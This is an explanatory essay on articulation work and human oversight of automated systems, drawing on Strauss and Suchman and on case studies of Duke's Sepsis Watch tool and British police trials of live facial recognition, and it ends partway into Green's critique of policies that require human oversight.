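# Articulation Work in the Human Oversight of Automated Systems

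## What articulation work is and where the idea comes from

Articulation work is the work of fitting tasks, people and tools together so that a job gets done, and of getting the job back on track when something unforeseen happens. The sociologist Anselm Strauss, who studied work in hospitals, developed the concept in the 1980s, and researchers on computers in the workplace soon adopted it. It matters for automated systems, meaning software that produces a score, match, recommendation, decision or action using fixed rules or machine learning. Such software rarely fits every case, so the operator (the caseworker, nurse or police officer who uses or supervises it in daily work) has to deal with the cases that don't fit.

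One example is directory assistance, the service that finds telephone numbers for callers. Nardi (1998), in *A Web on the Wind*, an introduction to a set of studies of unnoticed work, mentions a caller who has lost her heating and wants to know whom to ring. A directory lists only names and numbers, so the operator must work out what has happened and which organisation deals with it before there is a name to look up. Telephone companies nevertheless tended to treat the job as rote, and some scripted it second by second.

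Michael Muller studied these operators at US West, a large telephone company, where a machine was to handle one part of each call and an operator the rest. The designers of the first version planned for a "canonical call", a single standard form of request, but real callers kept departing from it. Muller and his colleagues redesigned the service to divide time and content differently between machine and operator. According to Nardi, the new version did better than the first on customers' acceptance, operators' acceptance and time per inquiry, though she gives no figures, so the size of the gain is unknown. The task was to supply a telephone number, and the articulation work that designers could overlook was whatever the operator did so that a particular caller, directory and machine could arrive at one.

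### Strauss and the hospital ward

In *The Articulation of Project Work*, Strauss (1988) uses an ordinary hospital example to separate a task from its articulation. After some kinds of routine surgery, a patient may develop a lung infection. Nurses prevent it by getting the patient to cough up phlegm and take deep breaths at regular intervals. The coughing and deep breathing are the task, and the patient can do much of it alone.

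Patients recovering from an operation will not do their breathing and coughing exercises unless someone does the articulation work around them. Deep breathing hurts after surgery, so the nurse must coordinate the exercises with pain relief and choose a time when the pain is not at its worst. The patient needs to understand before the operation why the exercises are worth the discomfort, because the drugs may make it hard to pay attention afterwards. The nurse also has to judge how often and how vigorously the patient should do them, based on age, type of surgery, and the state of the heart and circulation. Any of this can go wrong. Before an emergency operation there is little time to explain the exercises, and the patient may resist them later. A doctor may misjudge the pain and prescribe too little relief. A respiratory therapist's sessions with a machine must also fit around the pain relief,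 which may be late because the nurse was busy with someone else.

Strauss distinguishes articulation work from the articulation process, though later writers often conflate them. Articulation work is the specific work of putting tasks, sequences of tasks and larger units in order. The articulation process is the whole effort, at every level of an organisation, to bring and keep the elements of a project together. It includes securing resources, dividing labour, and motivating and supervising people. Strauss says people do this by persuading, teaching and negotiating with one another, and also by manipulating and coercing.

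Everyone on a project does some articulation work. A few people have coordination in their job description, and Strauss calls their articulation work explicit. He calls the rest implicit, and gives the example of a research project's secretary, whom colleagues consider invaluable but seldom credit. The operators of automated systems mostly resemble the secretary. Their employers hire them to decide claims or care for patients, but the job also requires articulation work.

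The flow of work also breaks down. In a standard hip replacement, the staff may feel that coordination happens by itself and be unable to explain how. It rests on training, familiar equipment, and negotiations that people concluded years ago and have since forgotten. A minor hitch makes all this briefly visible. A serious one can set off what Strauss and his colleagues called a "cumulative mess." For example, doctors try another drug, it causes side effects, they prescribe something for those, new symptoms bring in new specialists, and people lose their tempers. Staff in a cumulative mess do a great deal of articulation work, so a large amount of it does not show that things are going well.

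Skilled articulation does not always serve the goal that superiors have set. Strauss gives the example, taken from the popular historian Cornelius Ryan, of the German general whom Hitler's command put in charge of defending Berlin in 1945. The general was short of men, supplies and honest information. He improvised brilliantly, concealed much of what he was doing from the high command, and pursued a private aim of holding out as long as he could with the least destruction to the city and its civilians. Few readers will side with the high command, but the same problem arises whenever a caseworker works around a system to get the result she thinks is right. She may be right, but her employer has not agreed to her aim and cannot see what she is doing, so it has no way to tell.

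In his 1988 paper, Strauss names articulation work and describes it well, but he does not try to show whether it catches errors or otherwise improves outcomes. He deliberately sets aside questions of efficiency and wants the participants' own estimates only as data. His material, drawn from hospital fieldwork and other people's histories, is illustrative. He also limits the scheme to projects, and thinks that whole organisations probably need other models. The scheme covers casework only because he counts the care of each patient as a project, and a benefit claim or a police inquiry is a project in much the same sense.

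### Plans, maps and scripts

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, gave the best-known reason to doubt that good enough plans would remove the need for articulation work. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, the thesis behind her 1987 book, Suchman (1985) challenged the view, then common in cognitive science, that a plan in a person's head directs what they do.

Suchman begins with an example of two navigators, which she takes from earlier anthropologists. The European navigator charts a course and spends the voyage trying to stay on it. If something unexpected happens, he changes the plan before acting. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and steers by wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to where he is going at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argues that all action, planned or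 not, is fundamentally like the Trukese navigator's. In her view, a plan is a resource that people consult along the way. It is necessarily vague beforehand, because nobody can foresee the circumstances. Afterward, people use it to tell a tidy story that leaves out the improvising.

Suchman draws a comparison with a map. A mapmaker can leave out most of the landscape because the traveller will see it for herself. The map is useful only if she can match it to the ground, and nothing on the map can do that for her. A risk score likewise leaves out most of a case, so an operator who knows the case has to work out what the score means for it.

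Suchman argues that designers cannot simply put in what is missing, drawing on an exercise that the sociologist Harold Garfinkel gave his students. He asked them to write down a short conversation on the left of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood by it. The more exactness he demanded, the longer the right-hand column grew, because each explanation brought in further things to explain. The students eventually gave up and called the task impossible. Suchman makes the same point with her own case study of a large photocopier, whose computer-based help system was supposed to act as an expert on using the copier. The designers had assumed that users follow plans. After analysing how people actually dealt with the system, Suchman concluded that its insensitivity to particular circumstances both made the design feasible and limited it.

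In another of Garfinkel's experiments, which she also discusses, students asked a counsellor in a different room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. They did not know that he was answering at random, and they found advice in his answers. When one answer contradicted an earlier one, they decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime or had a deeper purpose. The experiment involved no automated system, and people may well trust a counsellor more than a program. But it should worry supporters of human oversight, because the skill that lets people use thin or clumsy output also lets them find meaning in random answers.

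The Danish researcher Kjeld Schmidt challenged Suchman's account in *Of maps and scripts* (1999). He argued that the evidence behind the received view of plans was weaker than his colleagues had believed, and that other studies contradicted it. In his view, formal procedures serve as maps on some occasions and as scripts on others. This seems right, and it matters a good deal for oversight. An operator may check a recommendation against the case or simply carry it out, and we can't predict from a general theory of action which she will do on a busy afternoon.

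### Software for people who work together

Schmidt had by then helped bring articulation work into computing. In 1992 he and Liam Bannon wrote the article *Taking CSCW Seriously* for the new field of computer-supported cooperative work (reprinted in Schmidt 2011, *Cooperative Work and Coordinative Practices*). Much of the field was then building software for "groups", which it imagined as small, stable and harmonious, with equal members. Schmidt and Bannon pointed out that most cooperation instead involves large and shifting numbers of people with different training and conflicting motives, some of whom never meet, and none of whom knows everything.

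Schmidt and Bannon define two people as cooperating when each relies on the quality and timeliness of the other's work. Sharing a scarce resource is not enough, since users of the same mainframe computer would each be happier if the others went away. People who depend on each other in this way also have to divide, allocate, schedule and mesh their work. Schmidt and Bannon took the idea of this additional work, called articulation work, from Strauss and concluded that designers of computer systems for cooperative work should support it.

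Strauss treats articulation as part of getting anything done, whereas Schmidt and Bannon call it an overhead cost, "extraneous" to the activities that directly make the product. In their account, people accept this cost because they could not do the job alone, and they reduce it with schedules, standard procedures, lines of authority and shared schemes of classification, which spare them from settling everything afresh. Schmidt and Bannon did not think such devices could eliminate the cost. Following Elihu Gerson and Susan Leigh Star, who had written on due process in the workplace, they held that the devices themselves need articulation work. The newsletter *1992* gives an everyday example in *Taking CSCW Seriously* (2020) of software teams that own a project-tracking program but still keep a wall of paper notes, which they sort first and type in afterwards.

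Some field evidence suggests that new tools add to articulation work. *Always Articulating* (Sawyer and Tapia, 2006) follows police and other criminal justice officers in one Pennsylvania county who received mobile access to the state's justice databases. Five officers used laptops for three months, then thirteen, including the same five, used handheld computers for another three. Adding a modem card to the laptops already in patrol cars looked trivial, but many laptops had no room for the card, the card drained a battery already under strain, and licence terms for other software on some machines ruled out new programs. Officers on foot carried more than 25 pounds of equipment, so a handheld computer had to replace something else. Vendors, administrators and officers had foreseen little of this. Sawyer and Tapia conclude that articulation accumulates as work takes on new tasks and technologies.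 The trial was small, and participants got to keep the devices, which if anything should have made them more patient with the problems.

Schmidt and Bannon's 1992 article says that people sometimes cooperate so that they can approach a problem in several ways and offset one another's biases. Today this reads like an argument for human oversight, because a caseworker who reviews a machine's recommendation is supposed to offset its biases in the same way. But she can do this only if she reaches her own view, and the article is about people cooperating with people. A risk score hardly counts as a colleague by its definitions. It is more like a production schedule, which someone else made and the user must fit to the day's events. The people the caseworker depends on are those who designed the software and entered the data, and she has probably never spoken to them.

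### Planning ahead and repairing on the spot

By the end of the 1990s, "articulation work" had at least two meanings. In 1988, Strauss used the term to include arrangements people make before anything goes wrong, such as the talk with a patient on the eve of surgery. *From Articulation Work to Categorical Work*, a passage by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, narrows it to work "done in real time to manage contingencies". Their example is a speaker who quickly prints and assembles a handout because the host forgot to order a projector. Strauss also moved towards this narrower meaning in a late article with Star, which Sawyer and Tapia quote. It describes articulation work as what gets things back "on track" after the unexpected. Sawyer and Tapia's own definition, "work that enables other work", is much broader. It covers buying a laptop and changing printer toner, and seems to exclude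 almost nothing done in an office.

An employer can put planned coordination into a job description, train people for it and allow hours for it. Nobody can schedule a repair, but an employer can leave enough slack for one. A researcher who counts only repairs will underrate an operator whose preparation made them unnecessary. It is best to use "articulation work" for both and say which is meant, since supervising an automated system involves both. A nurse may enter a patient's details carefully so that an alarm will be meaningful, which is planning, and later have to work out why the alarm keeps sounding, which is repair.

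Recent writing on automation tends to emphasise repair. *Matched Starts, Divergent Objects* (Çögenli, 2026) cites a 2023 study of frontline workers in which Fox and colleagues use "patchwork" to mean the calibrating, troubleshooting and fixing that bridge the gap between what a technology promises and what it does. It also cites academics who recorded their own dealings with generative AI for four months and found articulation work there too. These settings are very different from the surgical ward, but the concept still seems to fit them fairly well.

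### Why the work goes unseen

Managers who introduce a new system usually begin with a description of the existing work, which tends to leave out articulation work. Star and Strauss (1999) explain this omission in *Layers of Silence, Arenas of Voice* by arguing that no work is visible or invisible in itself. People see work through indicators, such as straining muscles, a finished object or a changed state of affairs, and they negotiate which indicators count.

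Nardi summarises three ways in which work becomes invisible. In the first, people see the product but not the person who made it, as when nobody notices the domestic worker who cleaned the house. In the second, people see the worker but overlook the work, which is what usually happens to nurses. In the third, an organisation knows its staff only through formal indicators, which hide both the worker and the work. All three can happen to an operator of an automated system, but the third deserves most attention here because software produces indicators so easily. A count of cases closed per hour, for example, leaves out the telephone call that made it possible to close one of them.

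Workers themselves help make articulation work hard to see, and the better they are at it, the less visible it becomes. Schmidt (1998) compares people who cooperate well to acrobats, who take pains to make their act look effortless. Competent colleagues tell others what they need to know and keep the rest to themselves, to avoid complicating everyone else's work.

An organisation that cannot see work may abolish it by accident. Nardi describes how Apple closed its corporate library, which she thought was perhaps the best industrial library in the world, in a round of budget cuts. Staff had shown a senior executive round in the hope of saving it, and he asked whether the engineers shouldn't already know all this. Hidden tasks are not necessarily valuable, and exposing them is not always kind, since people who make their adjustments visible may suffer for it. Star and Strauss claim only that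 when a kind of work is missing from the records, this is weak evidence that nobody is doing it.

### Oversight, and what would make a decision legitimate

Human oversight is any arrangement in which people can check, correct or stop an automated system. Some oversight is done case by case. A caseworker who reads each file before a refusal goes out may notice that the software has confused two claimants with the same surname, but she will not notice that it refuses claims from one district twice as often as claims from another. To find that pattern, someone has to monitor the whole system by watching rates, complaints and patterns of error, and a person who does only that will miss the confusion between the two claimants. People who talk about keeping a human "in the loop" often do not say which of these jobs the human has.

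A reviewer overrides a system's output when she records a decision that departs from it. She uses a workaround when she gets a different result without openly rejecting the output, for example by changing an entry and running the calculation again. She ratifies the output when she accepts it without any check that could have led her to reject it. A caseworker who signs without opening the file ratifies the output, while one who first studies the file and finds that the software was right does not. Both leave identical records, so it is hard to tell from records whether oversight works.

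All of this requires discretion, the room that rules and superiors leave an official to decide a case by judgement. Strauss observed that delegated responsibility almost always comes with accountability and some discretion, while some person or body keeps the authority to monitor and correct the work. The operator of an automated system is on both sides of this arrangement, because she supervises the software while her superiors supervise her.

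If she does her part well, is the decision legitimate? "Legitimate" has three senses that are easy to confuse. A decision may be lawful, meaning that the right body made it under the right rules; justified, meaning that someone could give the person it binds good reasons for it; or accepted, meaning that the person goes along with it.

In an invented case, a woman claiming benefits receives four months of unpaid wages in one payment. The regulations require the benefits office to treat any payment as income for the month in which it arrives. The software applies this rule, and a caseworker checks the sum and signs the refusal. The refusal is lawful but hard to justify to the woman, who is no better off than a neighbour whose employer paid on time and whose claim succeeded. She accepts it because the letter is courteous and has a real person's name at the bottom. If the caseworker instead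 spreads the wages over four months in the form, the software approves the claim. This result is easier to justify and the woman is delighted with it, but it is unlawful. Human involvement secured her acceptance in the first version without improving the decision, and arguably improved the decision in the second by breaking a rule.

People who study operators disagree about which of these stories is typical, and about what to do in response. Some think automated systems work only because operators adapt them to the cases at hand. Others think human reviewers mostly approve what the machine recommends, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite available evidence against it. A third group thinks operators do use their discretion, and that this makes their decisions worse. A fourth thinks reviewers can catch errors, provided their job is designed to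 let them.

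## The view that automated systems work because operators adapt them

Ethnographers who have studied automated systems by watching operators work and talking to them tend to think that a system is still unfinished when it goes into use. Operators finish it by adapting it to the ward or street where they work, and they have to keep adapting it as conditions there change. If this is right, a manager who credits a good result to the software alone is overlooking the operators' work.

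On this view, designers must decide in advance which data the software will use, how high a score must be to set off an alarm, and who will see the alarm. They design for a typical site, which no real site quite matches. Data go missing, or the alarm goes off while the doctor is resuscitating someone, and whoever is there has to deal with it. More rules would not solve the problem because every explanation needs a further one, a point Suchman took from Garfinkel's students. If the view is right, the same product should perform differently in two places if the operators there treat it differently.

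In *Repairing (with) Algorithmic Systems*, an editorial introducing five studies of public bodies, Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala remark that algorithmic systems "never seem to be quite finished". In one of the studies, Marja Alastalo and Iiris Lehto observed a data team in Finnish primary healthcare whose software robot was supposed to validate records automatically. The robot never fully worked or fully broke down, and it needed constant help from people. Their findings suggest that other automation projects may be similar.

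Some of this adaptation happens before a system has an operator. In *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning*, Fahimi, Russo and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fair AI, the field that tries to detect and reduce discrimination by algorithms. They use an idea from Joan Fujimura, who studied cancer research and held that a research problem is "doable" only when the experiment, the laboratory and the wider world of funders, regulators and other researchers all line up. Running the experiment is production work, and getting everything to line up is articulation work. Fahimi and colleagues call small adjustments tinkering. For example, a doctoral student whose supervisor is short of time might shift the timetable or send video updates instead of asking for long meetings.

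The ten computer scientists paid some attention to social research on fairness, but they also had to write proposals, find money and staff, and get hold of data and models. These tasks kept pulling them back to what their discipline expected. If they are typical, a fairness method may leave out an awkward social question because researchers could not make it doable, and an operator may face that question later in a real case. This is an inference, since the interviews were with researchers, most of whom had worked on the same EU-funded project.

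### Five kinds of adaptation

Operators can adapt a system at any point between the data that go in and what happens to people afterwards. The earliest form of adaptation is *preparing inputs*. In another of the studies that Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala introduce, François Lambotte and Anja Martin-Scholz describe experts at French cancer registries who repair records by hand. They fill in missing details and maintain informal arrangements with the institutions that supply the data. France's national AI strategy changed how the country governs health data, which gave them more repair work. Caseworkers who alter an entry to get a different answer are also preparing inputs, though this practice is more open to misuse.

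The next task is *choosing settings and placement*. Software that raises alarms needs a threshold. A low threshold produces many false alarms and a high one misses cases, and the right choice depends partly on how many people are free to respond. Someone must also decide where to point a camera or whose screen will show the alarm.

*Interpreting an output against the case* means asking whether it makes sense for the particular person. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* (2026) describes Adam Hart, a nurse with 14 years' experience who was helping out in a Nevada emergency department when a sepsis alert came up for a patient on dialysis. Sepsis is a dangerous complication of infection, and staff often treat it with intravenous fluids, which failing kidneys cannot clear. The alert reportedly led to a plan to give fluids, but a clinician stepped in and the patient did not receive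 them. The patient might well have had sepsis, as the alert indicated, but the usual treatment could still have done harm.

Many operators cannot act on a system's output themselves, so they spend time negotiating with colleagues who can. A nurse needs a doctor's agreement before treatment starts, and a police officer watching a screen needs someone on the street to act.

Finally, there is *repairing the consequences*, which includes undoing mistakes and coping with everything else the system has disrupted. Minna Ruckenstein, in the same collection, held workshops with physicians whose employer had introduced a data platform to improve healthcare. The platform disrupted their work and left them with repetitive tasks later. She calls this a "darker" form of repair because it mainly burdens those who do it.

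Fox and colleagues' "patchwork" falls mostly under settings and repair. The term is useful because it places the shortfall in the technology, rather than treating a worker who spends an hour getting a machine to do what the vendor said it would as slow or resistant.

### A risk score and a telephone

Duke University Hospital, in North Carolina, built a tool called Sepsis Watch to detect sepsis early in its emergency department. Sepsis is treatable but hard to diagnose, and delay can be fatal. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish began studying the tool during its development, and Elish (2018) reports about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation from that period. *Repairing Innovation*, by Elish and Watkins, describes how the tool disrupted the usual relations between staff once it was in use, and how the hospital's rapid response nurses did most of the work of repairing them.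 Elish and Watkins think that people who admire innovation generally overlook this work because they credit only whoever built the model.

*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) gives the most detailed account of what the nurses did on the telephone. It is based on interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019. The interviews began four months after the launch, so people had had time to develop habits and complaints.

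Duke's team developed the model from 42,000 hospital stays. Every hour, it uses each patient's latest vital signs, laboratory results and medication, along with background facts such as earlier illnesses, to estimate how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. An application then shows each patient as a coloured card. Black means the patient already meets the definition, and red, orange and yellow mean high, medium and low risk. The team simplified a continuous score into colours so that staff would have less to take in.

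The rapid response nurses watch the cards from elsewhere in the hospital. When a black or red one appears, a nurse reads the patient's record and telephones the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse helps make sure that staff order and complete a standard set of tests and treatments, called the bundle. The nurse keeps checking and calls again if something is missing.

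A nurse who hasn't seen the patient therefore has to call a busy doctor, often a stranger, about a disease that emergency doctors think about all day. The nurses worked out their own ways of making these calls. They saved up several patients from one area of the department for a single call, and avoided calling just before a shift change. Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair* also mentions that they used their knowledge of the team's schedules. Some opened by asking whether it was a good time. One liked to mention the patient's cough, or the antibiotics already ordered, before asking whether the physician was thinking of sepsis, so that the physician could tell the caller had read the record.

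Elish and Watkins call part of this work emotional labour, meaning the effort of managing one's own and other people's feelings as part of a job. It seems to have worked. Physicians told Sandhu that they tended to ignore automatic alerts in the electronic record, which slowed them down, but that a human caller got their attention at once. One physician compared the nurse to an air traffic controller who gathers everything and passes it to the right people.

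Physicians did not always welcome the calls from Sepsis Watch. One complained that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures. A physician who ordered them was already considering infection, so the caller was repeating the physician's own suspicion. Another recalled at least two patients who had gone to intensive care without a call, and false alarms for people whose lung disease had flared up. According to one nurse, some physicians feared in the early days that if they declined to treat a patient who later developed sepsis, a record of the warning would help somebody sue them.

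The nurses could not explain the score either. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro recalls doctors asking why the tool had picked out a patient: "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." She and her colleagues could instead offer their own reading of the record. This helped somewhat, because the model's designers had not read the patient's notes and the physician might have missed something in them.

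There were two drawbacks. Nurses were uneasy about calling with little evidence, so they often waited for more information to appear in the record. Waiting made them more credible, but it used up some of the time the model was supposed to gain, even though the model could already predict well within an hour of a patient's arrival. Nurses were also reluctant to argue with physicians. One told Sandhu that there was no arguing with a physician who was not worried about sepsis, because the physician knew the patient and the nurse was looking at a screen. Nurses were therefore poorly placed to correct a physician who had wrongly dismissed a true alarm, although physicians could correct false ones.

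In Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis*, the project's manager, William Ratliff, says that bundle compliance averaged 28 per cent from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and 63 per cent over the next two quarters. But the hospital introduced the model, the training and the telephone calls together, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show how much each contributed to this large rise. One physician described being more alert to sepsis partly from imagining the nurses upstairs and waiting for the telephone to ring. A fairly poor model might have had some of that effect too. Bundle compliance also measures the treatment given rather than lives saved.

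Sandhu's interviews have their own bias, since four of the 15 interviewees had helped to develop the program and several of the people behind the study were named inventors of the model. Even so, the physicians complained frankly, and they and the nurses agreed on the main point supporting the ethnographers' case, that without the nurses, doctors would probably have treated Sepsis Watch as one more alert to dismiss. In response to the interviews, the hospital stopped requiring a call when physicians had already ruled out sepsis or begun treatment.

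### From the camera to the street stop

Live facial recognition is a harder case for the ethnographers because a mistake can do more harm than a nurse's unnecessary telephone call does to a patient. A person whom police stop by mistake may be delayed for half an hour and lose some dignity, or be arrested for something else.

In live facial recognition, a camera scans the faces of passers-by and software compares them with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If a face is similar enough to one on the list, the software issues an alert. During the two main British trials, operators in a van then compared the photographs. If they thought the match was credible, they asked nearby officers to find the person and check their identity.

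*'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion* (Fussey, Davies and Innes) combines separate studies of these trials, one run by South Wales Police and the other by London's Metropolitan Police. South Wales Police funded the Welsh study, and a research council funded the London one. Researchers observed operations for 35 hours in Wales and more than 50 in London. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) follows the last six London deployments almost alert by alert.

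Police first had to decide where to put the cameras. They justified a trial in Stratford, east London, by local rates of violence and robbery, but set up at a shopping centre almost half a mile from the worst spot, partly because the equipment was easier to install there. They justified a trial in Leicester Square by crime connected with the West End's nightlife, but ran it by day because the cameras performed badly in low light. In Cardiff, a flag seller set up a stall near the camera, and a large Italian flag kept blowing across the view. The operators discussed having the stall moved, but came to think it might help, because people looked up as they approached it.

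Officers also built a watchlist for each deployment. The Welsh lists ran from nine people, for a royal visit, to 1,262, for a rugby match, and the longest in the observed London deployments had 2,401. The lists included people wanted on warrants, suspects and missing people. One Welsh operation added people whom intelligence officers suspected of picking pockets at concerts. London staff had to assemble each entry by hand from several databases, and some entries were out of date. One person stopped in Soho was correctly identified but claimed that the courts had already dealt with the listed offence. Officers made an arrest anyway, for a lesser offence they found on the police computer.

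For the 2017 Champions League football final in Cardiff, South Wales Police collected photographs from British, Spanish, Italian and other European agencies. Some came from surveillance operations and showed people smiling, squinting or tilting their heads, which made their faces harder for the algorithm to analyse. To suit the software, the force then began a programme to improve how officers took all new custody photographs.

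The software gives every comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1, and its supplier recommended issuing alerts at 0.55. London kept this threshold. South Wales raised it over time to 0.59, which makes each alert more likely to be correct but increases the risk of missing someone on the list. Both forces considered how many officers they had available to make stops. Camera settings also caused problems when a Welsh officer who was used to ordinary CCTV zoomed out to see more of the street. This overloaded the processors, and the system stopped detecting faces.

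Two operators usually judged each alert. They compared eyes, noses, jaws and hairlines, and some also considered the offence on the watchlist, which is irrelevant to whether two pictures show the same face. South Wales Police had trained its operators to ignore the similarity score. Operators still often read high scores aloud, and in London a high score sometimes determined the decision. When operators disagreed about whether to stop someone, those in London always ended up deciding to do so, but those in South Wales did not.

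Officers made some decisions very quickly. On the first day in Soho, the radio and the tablets failed, and an officer left the van and chased a suspect across Leicester Square. The match was wrong, as the person on the watchlist had moles, the suspect had none, and their eye colours differed. The next day an officer again hurried out after a match while colleagues were still discussing it. They were starting to think the age difference made it unlikely, but an identity check proved the match correct. The two cases don't quite show that operators need only slow down, because the colleagues who took longer in the second case were leaning towards the wrong answer.

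Officers on the street were told at briefings to explain the trial, offer a leaflet and ask for the person's name. Most people they checked produced an identity document. If someone didn't, officers could use a mobile fingerprint scanner, and if the person refused, officers could arrest them and establish their identity at a police station. The table gives the results, with the eleven later Welsh events added together.

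| | South Wales: Champions League final | South Wales: eleven later events | London: six observed deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 2,632 | 268 | 42 |
| Judged credible by operators | 78 (3%) | 80 (30%) | 26 (62%) |
| Stopped, with identity checked | Not given | Not given | 22 |
| Proved correct | Not given | Not given | 8 |

The Welsh figures come from Fussey and colleagues and the London ones from Fussey and Murray. The London counts of alerts, credible matches and correct matches in the joint article each add up to one more, apparently because they include a second alert for somebody who walked past the cameras twice.

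In London, four people whom operators wanted to stop disappeared into the crowd, and 14 of the 22 whom officers did stop were the wrong person. Operators rejected another 16 alerts, but nobody checked the identities of those people, so some of the rejections may also have been mistakes. Even if all 16 rejections were right, operators would have caught a little over half of the wrong alerts (16 of 30), leaving aside the four people who got away. At Stratford, operators accepted all five of the alerts that were counted, and all five were wrong. Operators did not reject any alert until almost halfway through the third observed deployment.

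The contrast with Wales partly supports the ethnographers' prediction. Both forces used algorithms from the same company, NEC, and started from the same recommended threshold, yet operators accepted 3 per cent of alerts at the Cardiff final and 62 per cent in London. The photographs, the crowds and the operators' habits all differed. South Wales also upgraded its algorithm partway through, so its operators were not responsible for all of its later improvement. The Welsh counts record only which alerts operators thought credible, so they cannot be used to tell which force's operators judged better.

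### Making a tool work and making it right

A sceptic can accept all of this and still object that work that makes a tool function does not necessarily make its output correct. Duke's nurses would presumably have been just as tactful about a wrong score as about a correct one. They might find an error by reading the record, but not by asking a doctor whether it is a good time to talk.

Repair can also hide a fault. Kevin Carillon, in the collection that Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala edited, studied a public service media organisation whose recommendation system kept breaking down. Staff kept it running with fixes that deliberately left the underlying cause alone, which he calls "patching". The term resembles Fox and colleagues' "patchwork", and the same work might fit both, since it can keep a defective tool usable while hiding the defects from people who could remove them. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala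 recall an older argument by the political theorist Langdon Winner that people who repair something at least implicitly concede that it has a desirable place in the world. He thought people should sometimes leave a broken system broken long enough to ask whether they want it.

The objection is more serious in the police case, where adaptation seems to have affected whom officers found suspicious. Fussey and colleagues draw on the criminologist David Matza's idea of "bureaucratic suspicion", in which police start from people already on file instead of following the evidence from a particular crime. Officers using a watchlist made from custody photographs necessarily start this way. Police already focus disproportionately on young people and some ethnic minorities, so photographs of these groups are more likely to be on file. If the software is also less accurate for some people of colour,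 as other research has suggested, the two problems may compound each other.

The alert gives officers a reason to look. An officer who recognises a suspect in the street starts from memory, but in these trials officers started from a computer's suggestion, with a name and perhaps a serious offence attached. London's briefings made the suggestion harder to doubt. One officer claimed the system was "100% effective" at spotting people on the list. Shifts were also long and dull, and Fussey and colleagues think boredom may have made officers keener to act on a rare alert. Fussey and Murray call the result a "presumption to intervene".

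Officers even suspected people for whom there was no alert. At the first Romford deployment, in east London, some people refused to walk past the cameras, and so many officers became involved in arresting them that the deployment finished early. In a research trial, avoiding the cameras would have been an ordinary way of declining to take part, but officers could treat it as a sign of guilt.

Defenders of the ethnographers' view can reasonably reply that operators at the Cardiff final rejected 2,554 alerts. It is hard to believe that the public would have been better off if software had sent officers after all those people, even if there had been enough officers. Much of the harm also came from decisions about watchlists and locations, which people would have to make however little they left to the operator in the van, so a force could not eliminate discretion by automating the comparison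 of faces.

Recognising the adaptation also makes it easier to control. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. Fussey and colleagues think the court missed much other discretion, including the operators' judgement of each match. This is one reason they prefer "assisted" to "automated" facial recognition. If courts and senior officers believe a machine identifies people, they have no reason to ask how operators settle disagreements, or why operators in London always settled them in favour of a stop.

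Repair can also change how things are done. Lehtiniemi and Tarkkala use Christopher Henke and Benjamin Sims's distinction between maintenance, which preserves an existing arrangement, and transformation, which changes it. Duke changed its rule about telephone calls after listening to the people who made and received them. That was a welcome change, but transformation can also go badly. South Wales Police's better custody photographs should reduce false matches, but they also make it easier to search for people the police have arrested before.

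The reply shows that systems like these need adaptation and that pretending otherwise is dangerous, but not that the adapted system is accurate or fair. Fussey and colleagues do not claim that it is, and say that they have set the ethical debate aside. To find out whether operators improve decisions, a researcher has to know which outputs were wrong. The London researchers could compare operators' judgements with identity checks, at least for the people whom officers stopped, and the results were not very encouraging.

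### Police use since the trials

Live facial recognition is now routine in parts of Britain. Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion* (late 2025) reports that police scan millions of faces a year and regularly take cameras to events and busy areas in places such as London and Cardiff. Early deployments were months apart. Watchlists have also grown. Karen Yeung, an academic, told a House of Lords committee in December 2023 that one deployment at Oxford Circus had used more than 9,700 images, about four times as many as the longest list in the observed London trials.

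Police forces say that a human always decides whether to approach someone. Yeung and Wenlong Li argued in September 2025 that an alert alone does not give an officer reasonable suspicion, so a person approached only because of an alert can lawfully decline to answer questions. By the end of that year the Home Office had opened a ten-week consultation on a legal framework for the technology. The trials are too old, and the London counts too small, to show how often alerts are wrong today, but their evidence on what operators do with an alert may be less dated.

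An identity check can correct a false match only if officers are willing to believe the documents over the alert, as the case of Shaun Thompson suggests. Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime, was on his way home from volunteering with a youth outreach group in Croydon when the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched him to someone on its watchlist. He showed officers several identity documents, but according to Computer Weekly they held him for almost 30 minutes, repeatedly demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him. Thompson sought judicial review of the force's use of the technology, with a hearing due in January 2026, and Britain's equality watchdog got permission to intervene.

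## The view that human review mostly ratifies the machine

The officers who stopped Shaun Thompson had his identity documents in front of them and still trusted the computer. Critics of human oversight see this as typical. They think people who review a machine's recommendations will mostly approve them, and that requiring this review mainly makes everyone else worry less about the machine.

Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, sets out the fullest version of this argument. He collected 41 documents on how people should supervise algorithms in government, more than half of them laws or bills. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion. Seven ask for "meaningful" human input, though none of them defines it precisely. His argument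 runs roughly like this:

1. Many policies let governments use algorithms in important decisions on condition that a person oversees them.
2. People cannot reliably do what this oversight demands.
3. Requiring oversight reassures the public even when the oversight fails, and it puts an operator between the harm and the people who chose the tool.
4. So these policies lend credit to flawed tools and move the blame onto operators.

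Green uses "human oversight" to mean someone's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular output. The term doesn't cover an agency's monitoring of refusal rates across districts, which he would like to see more of. He wants agencies to justify a tool publicly before they adopt it, with evidence that people can oversee it.

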